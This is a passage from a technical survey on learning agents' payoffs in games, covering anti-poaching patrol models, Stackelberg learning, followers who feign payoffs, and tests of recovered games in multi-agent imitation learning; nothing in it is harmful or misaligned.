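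Ecologists handle this with an occupancy model, which separates the probability $r$ that poachers are active from the probability $p_j$ that visit $j$ detects them. The probability of finding nothing all month is

$$(1-r) + r\prod_j (1-p_j).$$

Suppose the probability $r$ that poachers are active is 30%, and each of two visits has a probability $p$ of 40% of detecting active poachers. Rangers will then find nothing 81% of the time, and when they find nothing, there is still a 13% chance that poachers were active. With only one visit a month, rangers could estimate only the product of $r$ and $p$. Repeated visits in the same month help separate the two, because they show how often one patrol finds activity that another missed.

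The first system for these parks, in 2014, used the subjective utility model. By 2017 researchers had largely turned to methods that predict where rangers will find snares without estimating payoffs. Kong and colleagues report that an ensemble of decision trees predicted better than a more complex model that treated poaching as a hidden variable, and that a one-month field test validated the ensemble. A five-month controlled field test supported a later hybrid model. Such tests can show whether rangers find more snares in the areas a model selects, but showing that poaching falls is harder because patrols also push poachers into neighbouring areas.

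Two studies from 2025 use generative models, which can represent many possible patterns of poaching. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) samples poachers' responses to a patrol and plans randomised patrols that remain effective against unfavourable ones, but it does not account for snares that patrols miss. Kong and colleagues account for missed snares by combining a generative model with an occupancy model. They start from a simple linear forecast because at most three years of data are recent enough to be useful. They measured how well their method ranked squares by risk, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. It averaged 0.411 in Murchison Falls, compared with 0.384 for the best alternative, and 0.205 in Queen Elizabeth, where the best alternative, ordinary logistic regression, scored 0.186. The method has not yet been piloted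 in the field.

Poachers also change in number and effort from season to season. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a defender a way to adapt to such changes. The defender's average shortfall against the best fixed patrol shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, even if the defender sees only the total result of each round's attacks. But the method assumes that attackers respond perfectly and that the defender already knows the payoffs of every type of attacker, so a park would still have to estimate those payoffs first.

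## Probing agents for their payoffs, and agents who mislead the learner

A defender who can change its patrols can generate informative data instead of waiting for it. Each new patrol gives the attacker a new choice, and the attacker's response can rule out payoffs that fit all the earlier attacks.

Suppose one guard covers target 1 with probability $x$ and target 2 with probability $1-x$, and the attacker gets a reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$ depending on the target, only if it isn't caught. Target 1 is worth $(1-x)R_1$ to the attacker on average, and target 2 is worth $xR_2$. Under a fixed patrol, a perfectly rational attacker's choices show only which of the two is worth more. But if the defender raises $x$ and the attacker switches to target 2 when $x$ reaches 0.6, the targets must be worth the same at that point. So $0.4R_1 = 0.6R_2$, and the second reward is two thirds of the first. The defender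 can find the switch by trying 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, halving the remaining range each time. With ten patrols, the defender can locate it to within a tenth of a percentage point.

One switch is not enough if the attacker also incurs an unknown penalty when caught. The defender then has to find a second switch while leaving some of the guard's time unused, for example by covering target 2 only 20% of the time. Two switches determine the four payoffs up to a scale and a constant, which is all a rational attacker's choices can reveal.

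### Followers who never make mistakes

A leader with more than two actions must find boundaries instead of a single switching point. For each follower action, the leader strategies that make it a best response form a region with flat sides. To locate a side, the leader can pick two strategies that get different responses, search the line between them for the point where the response changes, and repeat until it has enough points.

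*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) presented the first algorithm of this kind. It begins with random strategies, so it is slow when an important region of the strategy space is small. For example, a region a tenth as wide as the whole space in each of ten dimensions fills only one ten-billionth of it, so random strategies will almost never land there.

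Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia avoided this problem for security games in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (2014), where the defender starts with no information about the attacker's payoffs. Their method needs on the order of $n^{6.5}L$ responses, where $n$ is the number of targets and $L$ is the number of bits needed to write the payoffs. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (2019) reduced this to $n^3L$, which is about 3,000 times smaller for ten targets, ignoring constants. In general Stackelberg games, the number of responses needed can still grow exponentially with the size of the game.

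### Why mistakes make learning easier

If a follower makes mistakes according to the logit rule, its choices show which action it prefers and by how much. In the Stag-Hare game with β = 1, a follower chooses Stag 95% of the time when the leader commits to Stag and 27% of the time when the leader commits to Hare. The log odds of Stag are 3 and −1, so two commitments are enough to recover $d_S = 3$ and $d_H = 1$.

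Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that this works in general. If the leader has $m$ actions and can observe the follower's exact choice probabilities, $m$ linearly independent commitments are enough, however many actions the follower has. With $n$ follower actions, each commitment gives $n-1$ log odds, for a total of $m(n-1)$ equations, one for each payoff difference. Any term in the follower's payoff that depends only on the leader's action still can't be recovered.

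Haghtalab and colleagues proved in 2016 that three patrols are enough to learn an attacker's payoffs in a security game, provided that the patrols differ sufficiently. Each target's value to the attacker is a linear function of its own coverage alone, with an unknown slope and intercept. With $n$ targets there are $2n$ unknowns, less one because adding a constant to every target's value changes nothing. Each patrol gives $n-1$ log odds, so two patrols are one equation short and a third provides enough.

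Real leaders see single actions instead of probabilities. To estimate payoff differences within ε, with a risk δ of failure, Wu and colleagues need a number of responses of order

$$\frac{m \log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where ρ depends on how noisy the follower is and is about $1/n$ in typical cases. With ten actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk, this comes to about 76,000 responses, leaving out constants.

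The responses can matter even for actions a rational follower would never take. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower gets 0.9 from action 1 and 1 from action 2, whatever the leader does. The leader's payoffs are as follows.

| | Follower: action 1 | Follower: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: action 1** | 100 | 0.9 |
| **Leader: action 2** | −99 | 1.1 |

Against a rational follower, the leader should choose action 2 and get 1.1. But at β = 7.6, a value that Wu and colleagues take from experiments with people, the follower chooses action 1 32% of the time. The leader then loses 31 on average if it chooses action 2 and gets 32 if it chooses action 1.

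The method depends on knowing β. In the experiments that Wu and colleagues cite, estimates of β range from 4 to 16. A leader who assumes 16 when the truth is 4 will underestimate every payoff difference by a factor of four. This error doesn't matter if the leader only wants to predict the same follower. The advantage also disappears if the follower is too precise. At β = 16, a follower picks an action whose payoff is lower by 1 only about once in nine million rounds.

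### Choosing the most informative commitment

A leader who keeps to one strategy can earn less than it could have, however much data it collects. Suppose the leader gets 1 whenever the follower chooses Stag, and has always tossed a coin between Stag and Hare. As described earlier, a follower with $d_S = 3$ and $d_H = 1$ then behaves exactly like one with $d_S = -1$ and $d_H = -3$. The leader should commit to Stag against the first follower and to Hare against the second. Either choice earns 0.95 if it is right and 0.27 if it is wrong. The safest choice is to keep tossing the coin, which earns 0.73 against either follower. So whatever the leader does, it earns at least 0.22 less than it could have against at least one of them. A few rounds of committing to Stag would show which follower it faces.

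Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that chooses such experiments automatically when the follower's payoffs are weighted sums of known features. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the probabilities of the responses are to the unknown weights $w$. For a leader strategy $x$, this is

$$\mathcal{I}_x(w) = \beta^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_y\big[\bar\phi_x(y)\big],$$

where $\bar\phi_x(y)$ holds the average features that the follower gets from action $y$, and the covariance is taken over the follower's own choice probabilities. A strategy is informative if the follower's options differ in their features and the follower is still undecided between them.

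After each response, the algorithm estimates the weights by maximum likelihood and picks the strategy that maximises

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(G^{-1}\,\mathcal{I}_x(\hat w)\big),$$

where $G$ is the total information collected so far. Dividing by $G$ favours combinations of weights about which the leader knows little. In the Stag-Hare example, a leader with a long record of coin tosses and current estimates of 3 and 1 would commit to Hare next. Committing to Stag would tell it less, because the follower would almost certainly choose Stag.

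The guarantee concerns the leader's loss, meaning how much worse it does than with the best commitment against the true follower. With $d$ weights and $K$ adaptively chosen rounds, the loss is at most of order $d/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors and the scale of the payoffs. Halving it takes four times as many rounds. No method can improve on $\sqrt{d/K}$ in the worst case, so the dependence on $K$ is as good as possible. (Bergerault and colleagues also claim an average loss of order $\sqrt{d/K}$, but this doesn't follow from their theorem, since averaging a bound of $d/\sqrt{K}$ does not remove a factor of $\sqrt{d}$.)

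The theorem also requires a warm-up that grows exponentially with β times the largest permitted size of the weights. If that product is 3, with ten weights, ten follower actions and a 5% risk, the warm-up takes about 3.6 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm can run with a short warm-up or none, but then the guarantee does not apply.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the method on a simulated anti-poaching game, averaging results over 50 runs. It roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from a leader already playing an equilibrium strategy, which would not be available in a real park. The simulated rangers saw every poacher's action, whereas real rangers miss many snares.

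The algorithm also does not account for losses during learning. It chooses the most informative patrol even if that leaves a valuable area unprotected, and the guarantee covers only the final strategy. A park might accept some extra snares in exchange for information, but an airport could hardly leave a terminal unguarded for the same reason.

### Paying agents to reveal their payoffs

An observer who isn't a player can change the agents' choices by paying them. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* assumes only that each agent learns well enough to have little regret. A learning agent responds to past payments as well as current ones, so it may keep choosing an action it used to favour long after the payments have changed. This means the obvious method, raising the payment for an unpopular action until the agent switches to it, can fail.

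The paper's solution is to treat the payments as the observer's moves in a zero-sum game against the agent. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and payments lie between 0 and 2 with an average of 1 across the actions. After each round, the observer lowers the payments for the actions that the agent used most and raises the others:

$$p^{t+1} = \Pi\big[p^t - \eta\, x^t\big].$$

Here $x^t$ is the agent's mixed strategy, η is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted payments. The average payments approach the point where payoff plus payment is the same for every action. If two actions have payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3, the payments approach 0.8 and 1.2. These payments differ by 0.4, which is also the difference in payoffs.

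With several agents, the observer also sends signals. To learn what player 1 gains from Stag when player 2 chooses Stag, the observer signals player 2 to choose Stag and pays player 2 2 units for complying, more than player 2 could gain by refusing. The observer then learns player 1's payoffs by the single-agent method and repeats the process, this time paying player 2 to choose Hare. Using separate signals for each stage also keeps what an agent learned in one stage from distorting its behaviour in the next.

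This method recovers every payoff difference, but it requires large payments and many rounds. In each round, the observer pays about 1, the game's largest possible payoff, to the agent whose payoffs it is learning, and 2 to every other agent that follows its signal. For two players with two actions each, the upper bound for an error of 0.1 is about 500,000 rounds, ignoring constants and assuming that an agent's regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$. The paper's lower bound is far smaller, so a faster method may exist. An observer who then wants to steer the agents towards a particular outcome must pay a little extra to cover errors in its estimates.

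The limit on regret restricts how far an agent can misrepresent its payoffs. If its regret over $T$ rounds is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, it can imitate payoffs that differ from its own by up to $C/(2\sqrt{T})$ without the observer being able to tell it from a sincere agent. With $C = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, this difference is only 0.005. An agent willing to accept more regret can mislead the observer by more.

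### Feigning other payoffs

Let the rewards in the opening example be 6 and 4, as at the airport described earlier. A sincere attacker faces 60% coverage of target 1 and gets 2.4. But the attacker can pretend that the targets are equally valuable by switching when $x$ reaches 0.5. The defender then guards them equally, and the attacker attacks target 1 with a 50% chance of success instead of 40%, which raises its payoff to 3. The defender can't detect this from the attacks, because an attacker with equal rewards could behave the same way.

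Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) work through a similar example in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* and identify the attacker's best deception. A defender can always guarantee a certain payoff by playing its maximin strategy, which makes its worst outcome as good as possible. It will therefore never choose a patrol that covers the attacked target too little to give that payoff. The attacker's best deception leads the defender to a patrol that covers every target at just this minimum level, and the attacker then attacks its favourite target. This patrol is a maximin strategy, which the defender could have calculated without observing any attacks.

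The same limit applies in general Stackelberg games. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, prove that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. For each of its own actions $j$, the follower solves the linear program

$$\max_x\, u_F(x,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_L(x,j) \ge \max_{x'} \min_{\ell}\, u_L(x',\ell),$$

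and picks the best result. It can then quickly compute false payoffs that lead the leader to this outcome. They work by making the follower appear to respond badly for the leader whenever the leader tries for more.

One of their examples can be read as a game between a buyer and a seller. The seller commits to a probability of charging a high price, and gains 1 only if the buyer pays it. The buyer gets 1 from buying at the low price, 0 from buying at the high price, and 0.1 from going elsewhere. A seller who knows these payoffs charges the high price 90% of the time, and the buyer gets 0.1 on average. If the buyer instead acts as if going elsewhere were worth 0.99, the seller charges the high price only 1% of the time, and the buyer gets 0.99 on average.

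These results don't include the follower's losses while the leader is learning. In the two-target example, those losses are small. Each insincere response during the defender's search lowers the attacker's payoff by at most 1, so ten lower it by at most 10. The attacker then gains 0.6 in every later round and recovers the losses within 17 rounds. Deception makes less sense for someone planning one attack, or for a poacher who would bear the losses while other poachers shared the benefit.

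### What the leader can do about it

The leader can announce in advance how it will respond to whatever it learns. In the two-target example, the defender could commit to covering target 2 slightly less than the inferred optimum. An attacker who pretended the targets were equally valuable would then have to attack target 2 to keep up the pretence. It would get about 2, less than the 2.4 it could get by acting on its true payoffs.

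*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a ranger who can patrol one of two areas. Half the time, market prices make successful poaching worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2 (type A). Otherwise it is worth 1 in each (type B). A caught poacher always gets −1. If the ranger believes whatever it learns, a type-A poacher imitates type B and raises its payoff from 0 to 1, while the ranger's average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0. The ranger can instead adjust its patrol against type B slightly, so that type B prefers area 2. This barely lowers the ranger's payoff against type B, but a type-A poacher imitating type B would now get −1/3. (The paper's figure is −1, but the conclusion is the same.) The ranger's average payoff recovers to 0.2475.

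Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that even approximating the best set of responses is NP-hard in general. Security games are easier, and Gan, Guo and colleagues give a fast algorithm for those with a finite list of possible attackers. It maximises the defender's worst-case payoff as a share of what the defender would get if the attacker were sincere. In random games, ignoring deception reduced the defender's payoff only slightly unless the list included an attacker whose gains were exactly the defender's losses. Other attackers could then imitate that one, and the algorithm did much better than treating the responses as truthful.

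If the list is unknown, they suggest randomising which of several equally attractive targets the attacker is steered towards. A sincere attacker is indifferent between them, but an impostor can no longer be sure of being steered towards the one it prefers.

Deception can also help the leader. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, a leader facing a sincere follower defects, and both get 1. Suppose the follower acts as if mutual cooperation were worth 5 to it instead of 3, so that it cooperates only with a leader who is certain to cooperate. The leader then commits to cooperating, and both get 3. (In the version that Gan, Xu and colleagues give, the follower exaggerates more. A leader who can randomise would then cooperate only half the time, leaving the follower no better off than before.)

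Leaders can mislead followers too. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower learns by trying actions and favouring those that might turn out best. The leader first makes one action rewarding for the follower, then switches to a strategy that exploits the follower's high estimate of that action. In some games this gives the leader a higher payoff than any fixed commitment could. An observer who assumed the follower was best-responding to the leader's current strategy would misjudge the follower's payoffs.

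### Hiding an objective

An agent may want to conceal its payoffs without imitating anyone in particular. Kunal Pattanayak, Vikram Krishnamurthy and Christopher Berry studied this in 2022 under the name inverse-inverse reinforcement learning, with radars as the main application. An enemy who infers a radar's objective can interfere with the radar more effectively. The radar therefore departs slightly from its best actions, so that its true objective only barely passes the observer's test of which payoffs fit its behavior. An observer who picks an estimate from the middle of the feasible set will then probably be wrong. The radar's designer has to decide how much performance to give up for this concealment.

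In the two-target example, the attacker can mislead the defender while losing little. Suppose the defender tries coverages of target 1 spread evenly between 0 and 1. A sincere attacker with rewards of 6 and 4 gets 3.8 on average. Choosing targets by coin toss would hide its preferences completely but reduce its average payoff to 2.5. If it switches to target 2 when coverage of target 1 reaches 0.5 instead of 0.6, it loses only 0.05 on average, or 1.3%, yet the defender overestimates the second reward, relative to the first, by half. The loss is small because the false responses all occur where the two targets are worth nearly the same to the attacker, and the defender learns most about a sincere attacker from those patrols.

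The defender can allow for this by assuming that the attacker may give up some of its payoff to mislead. If the defender knows that the first reward is 6 and assumes that the attacker will give up at most 1 on any patrol, a switch at 0.5 implies a second reward anywhere from 4 to 8. The range includes the true reward, but the defender can no longer tell from it which target to guard more.

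## Testing a recovered game

Observers can't directly measure a driver's or a poacher's payoffs, so they have to judge a payoff estimate by its predictions. Some predictions are much easier to get right than others.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Fit to the observed play | Payoffs of zero fit any play perfectly |
| Prediction of held-out play | The held-out rounds come from the same players in the same equilibrium, so a table of frequencies can pass too |
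| Distance to known payoffs, in simulation | Payoffs that are numerically close can define a different game |
| Gains left to a deviating player | The search may overlook the best deviation, and a low gain doesn't show that the players are in the right equilibrium |
| Prediction after the game has changed | One change tests only the payoffs that matter for it |

An observer can make the second test harder by holding out whole situations instead of random rounds. For example, an observer with records from ten junctions can fit payoffs to nine and predict behavior at the tenth, which tests whether the payoffs carry over. Predicting random held-out meetings at the same ten junctions mostly tests whether the observer correctly counted how often each action occurred there.

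The third test depends on how closeness is measured. Doubling every payoff changes no decision but can greatly increase the distance from the true payoffs. Game A, the variant of the Stag-Hare game described earlier, has payoffs that correlate well with the true ones even though its incentives differ. It helps to put both games on a common scale and compare what a player gains by switching actions. This exposes the error in game A, where a player whose partner chooses Hare loses 1 by switching from Stag to Hare, but gains 1 in the true game.

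The fourth test is informative only if the observer trains policies on the recovered payoffs and then measures the gains with the true payoffs. If the observer used the recovered payoffs for both steps, the gains would be zero whenever those payoffs were all zero.

Even the fifth test cannot distinguish between the two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. Both predict how players will respond to a fine, but they imply different answers about whether it leaves the players better off.

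### Why matching the demonstrations is not enough

A policy can pass the first two tests perfectly and fail the fourth. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a learner that recommends actions to a group after watching an expert do so. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be player $i$'s value when everyone follows the recommendations σ, and $J_i(\sigma,f)$ its value when it alone applies a deviation $f$. The value gap between the expert $\sigma_E$ and the learner σ is

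$$\max_i\,\big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big].$$

The regret gap compares the players' largest gains from deviating:

$$\max_{i,f}\big[J_i(\sigma,f)-J_i(\sigma)\big] - \max_{i,f}\big[J_i(\sigma_E,f)-J_i(\sigma_E)\big].$$

For a single agent the two gaps are equal. With several agents, the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is large.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma gives a small example. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the experts cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. The record contains only cooperation, worth 30 to each player. A learner trained on it also cooperates, so the value gap is zero, but it has never seen how the experts respond to a defection. Suppose it simply keeps cooperating. A player who always defects then gets 50, and its partner gets nothing. Against the experts, the same deviation would earn only 14. Tang and colleagues split the deviator's gain into three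 parts:

$$\underbrace{(50-14)}_{\text{learner fails to punish}} + \underbrace{(14-30)}_{\text{gain against the experts}} + \underbrace{(30-30)}_{\text{value gap}} = 20.$$

Matching the record controls only the last part. More data would not help, because the experts never defect. Even if the learner tossed a coin after a defection, the deviator would gain 2.

A construction by Tang and colleagues shows that the gap can grow with the length of the game. Two players share a reward, which is 0 on the path the experts follow and 1 per step on a second path. If player 1 leaves the experts' path at the first step, play reaches a state that is missing from the record. There, the experts would recommend a joint action from which neither player could reach the second path by deviating alone. The learner recommends a different joint action, which lets player 1 reach the second path by deviating again.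 In a game of $H$ steps, player 1 therefore gains $H-2$ by deviating, although the learner matches every state and action in the record.

A regret gap of zero does not guarantee good play. If the experts always choose Stag and the learner always recommends Hare, no player in either pair can gain by deviating alone, but the learner's players get 1 each instead of 3.

### What it costs to repair

The learner needs information about what the experts would do after a deviation, which their demonstrations can provide if they visit every state. If the experts spend at least a share β of their time in each state, copying their actions keeps the regret gap to order $\varepsilon u H/\beta$, where ε is the copying error and $u$ bounds the loss from one wrong action. Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that remove the factor of $1/\beta$. MALICE gives more weight to recorded states that a deviator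 would visit often. BLADES doesn't need full coverage, because it tries out deviations and queries the experts in the resulting states. Both algorithms check every possible deviation, which is impractical because even with 20 states and three actions, a player has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies to deviate to.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, avoid this search in two-player zero-sum games. Their algorithm MURMAIL directs play towards states where the learner is uncertain and questions the experts in those states. It runs in polynomial time, but its bound on the number of questions grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where ε is now the Nash gap the observer will accept. Halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. Another version, MAIL-BRO, needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ questions, but requires a separate procedure that finds a best response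 to any policy.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, October 2025) reduced the number to order $1/\varepsilon^2$ and proved that no method can improve on this dependence on ε. Its algorithm, MAIL-WARM, first learns to reach each state while an expert plays the other side, and only then queries the expert.

They also showed why records alone can fail even in a game with three states. In a version of their example, player 2 can stay out, for a payoff of zero, or enter a room where both players choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 7 from player 2 if both choose heads and 2 if both choose tails, and loses 3 otherwise. An expert player 1 chooses heads a third of the time and would win 1/3 on average if player 2 entered, so player 2 stays out and the records contain no play in the room. A learner that chooses heads half the time loses 1/2 on average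 to a player 2 who enters and chooses tails. Because entering would be a mistake against the expert, a learner that prepares only for sensible opponents can still be exploited.

The bounds depend on a coverage ratio $C$, which measures how much more common a state can become after such a deviation than it is in the record. If $C$ is infinite, as here, no method that uses only the record can guarantee a small Nash gap. The table gives the bounds for behaviour cloning and the two algorithms that query experts. The example leaves out constants and logarithms and assumes ten steps, ten states, two actions per player, rewards between −1 and 1, and an acceptable Nash gap of 1.

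| Method | Questions to experts | Order of expert data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | $H^4SA\,C^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $200{,}000 \times C^2$ |
| MURMAIL | Yes | $H^{12}S^4A^5/\varepsilon^8$ | $3\times10^{17}$ |
| MAIL-WARM | Yes | $H^7S^3A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $8\times10^{10}$ |

By these bounds, cloning needs less data than MAIL-WARM unless a deviation can make some state more than about 600 times as common. These are worst-case bounds, so the algorithms may need far less data in practice. A more basic difficulty is that the experts have to answer questions about what they would do. A game-playing program can be queried in any position, but a poacher will not answer, and a driver may not know how they would react to a near-collision.

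If states resemble one another, a learner can sometimes fill the gaps without asking an expert. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies games whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The demonstrations then have to cover the features instead of every state. A driver who has never met a lorry at a particular junction may still have handled the same gap and speed elsewhere. The features must still capture the differences that matter. If every state had the same features, coverage would be perfect, but the learner could not tell a clear road from a blocked one. The paper also gives an algorithm that questions experts, and the number of questions it needs depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. A neural-network version clearly beat cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

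### When cloning limits exploitation

*Matching Multiple Experts*, by Antoine Bergerault, Volkan Cevher and Negar Mehr, examines when a small error in copying the experts guarantees a small Nash gap. If the experts visit every state, exactly matching how often they take each action in each state recovers their equilibrium. Matching only how often they visit each state does not guarantee a small gap, even if they visit every state. For example, the repeated Stag-Hare game has only one state, so every policy matches the experts' visits, including one where player 1 always chooses Stag and player 2 always chooses Hare. With γ = 0.9, player 2 could gain 30 by switching.

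Real copies are never exact. If each expert's policy is best whatever the others do, a copying error of $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$ limits the Nash gap for $n$ players to

$$\frac{2n\,\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error here is the total difference in action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit. For two players with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 4. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 20, so the guarantee is useful but loose.

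Without dominant strategies, the numerator gains a term $\delta(\varepsilon_{\text{BC}})$, which measures how far a player's best response can move when the others' policies change by $\varepsilon_{\text{BC}}$. If both experts always choose Stag in the Stag-Hare game, $\delta$ is zero as long as the copied partner chooses Stag more than a quarter of the time. If the experts play the mixed equilibrium, even a tiny error can move the best response from 25% Stag to always Stag, and the bound becomes useless.

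An observer who doesn't know the payoffs cannot calculate δ or confirm that a strategy is dominant. Using the recovered payoffs instead assumes that they are correct, which is what the test is supposed to establish. There is also no general shortcut for calculating exploitability from copying error. *Matching Multiple Experts* proves that even in a known game, computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

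### Whether the recovered rewards define the same game

Fu and colleagues, whose method infers rewards one player at a time, tested rewards as well as policies. In keep-away, a player could gain at most 0.067 by deviating from the learned policies, compared with 0.011 for the experts' policies and 41.3 for random play. The maximum gain was 0.032 for behaviour cloning and 0.033 for the adversarial method MA-GAIL.

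Fu and colleagues call the three methods roughly equivalent, but player 1's average return was −6.50 under their method, compared with −3.84 for the experts. Either the players reached a different equilibrium or the search missed some profitable deviations. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their regret figures depend on how well the search works.

Separate inference can miss how a player's reward depends on the other player's action, as in a game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the other gets −1. Each driver gets −10 if they crash and 0 if both swerve. From a record in which player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, the method gave player 2 a reward of 0.27 for going straight and −0.23 for swerving, whatever player 1 does. These rewards explain the record perfectly, but they predict that player 2 would crash into a driver who always goes straight,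 even though player 2 would get −1 by swerving and −10 by crashing.

To rule out such rewards, Fu and colleagues propose a criterion called player-agnostic rationality. Against every opponent strategy, the best value a player can get under the learned reward must be close to the best value under the true one. However, the criterion compares values rather than actions. Swapping the rewards for a player's own Stag and Hare actions would leave the best value unchanged against every opponent but would make the wrong action optimal. A reward that differs from the true one by a constant would fail the test, although it leads to the same behaviour. A more direct test is to find the best action under the learned reward and calculate how much value it loses under the true one.

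Fu and colleagues suggest learning from one player's games against different opponents, or using a setting where behaviour determines the payoffs. They took the second approach, using simulated auctions, and report that the recovered values generalised to new opponents.

### Comparing equilibrium assumptions on the same data

The January 2026 comparison by Aguirre Salazar and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its traffic results, also covers a game of Chicken. The table shows the average error per payoff weight for the two correlated-equilibrium methods and the noisy-response model.

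| Data | Linear program | Maximum likelihood | Noisy response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, 500 observations | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| Chicken, 1,000 observations | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.433 |
| Chicken, 2,000 observations | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| Traffic, 500 observations | 0.111 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| Traffic, 2,000 observations | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |

In Chicken, guessing 0.5 for all four weights would give an error of 0.15, so with 500 observations none of the models did much better than that guess. The noisy-response model implies that the players' actions are independent in the long run. Data from a single fixed game then provide only two frequencies, which cannot determine four weights and two precisions.

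The jump to 0.433 probably comes from the simultaneous rise in the fitted precisions from 0.5 to 2. Only the product of precision and payoff affects choices, so higher precisions would go with smaller weights. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues instead attribute the jump to greater sensitivity to sampling noise.

All the data in the table came from a correlated equilibrium, which favours the first two models. When simulated drivers received instructions from a signal, maximum likelihood predicted 86.4% of actions correctly and the linear program 41.8%. For drivers without a signal, the paper reports accuracy only for the noisy-response model. Its accuracy was the same whether the precisions were fixed at 1 or estimated at 1 and 3, although the estimated version matched the frequencies of joint actions better. Models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in ways that matter for payoffs.

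### Signs of trouble and their likely causes

| Sign | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs collapse to zero or become nearly equal | The method rewards low regret without fixing a scale, or flattens the payoffs to absorb noise | Fix the scale with a known payoff, such as a toll, and see whether held-out predictions improve |
| Estimates move with the starting point | The search stops at poor solutions, or many payoffs fit equally well | Compare the fits. If they are equally good, report the whole range of payoffs |
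| Estimates jump as data accumulate | The data do not separate precision from payoffs, or play is changing | Compare the products of precision and payoff, and fit early and late rounds separately |
| Weights change with the opponent | The reward is an average over one opponent's actions, or the player cares who the opponent is | Fit one reward that includes the opponent's action to all the opponents together |
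| No payoffs fit | The equilibrium assumption is wrong, the record mixes several equilibria, or the sample is noisy | Allow small errors, split the record by group or period, and try another equilibrium |
| Good fit but bad counterfactuals | The record covers too few situations, or the players have moved to another equilibrium | Give the model the others' actual new behaviour. If it then predicts the player's response, the error is probably in the predicted equilibrium and not in the payoffs |
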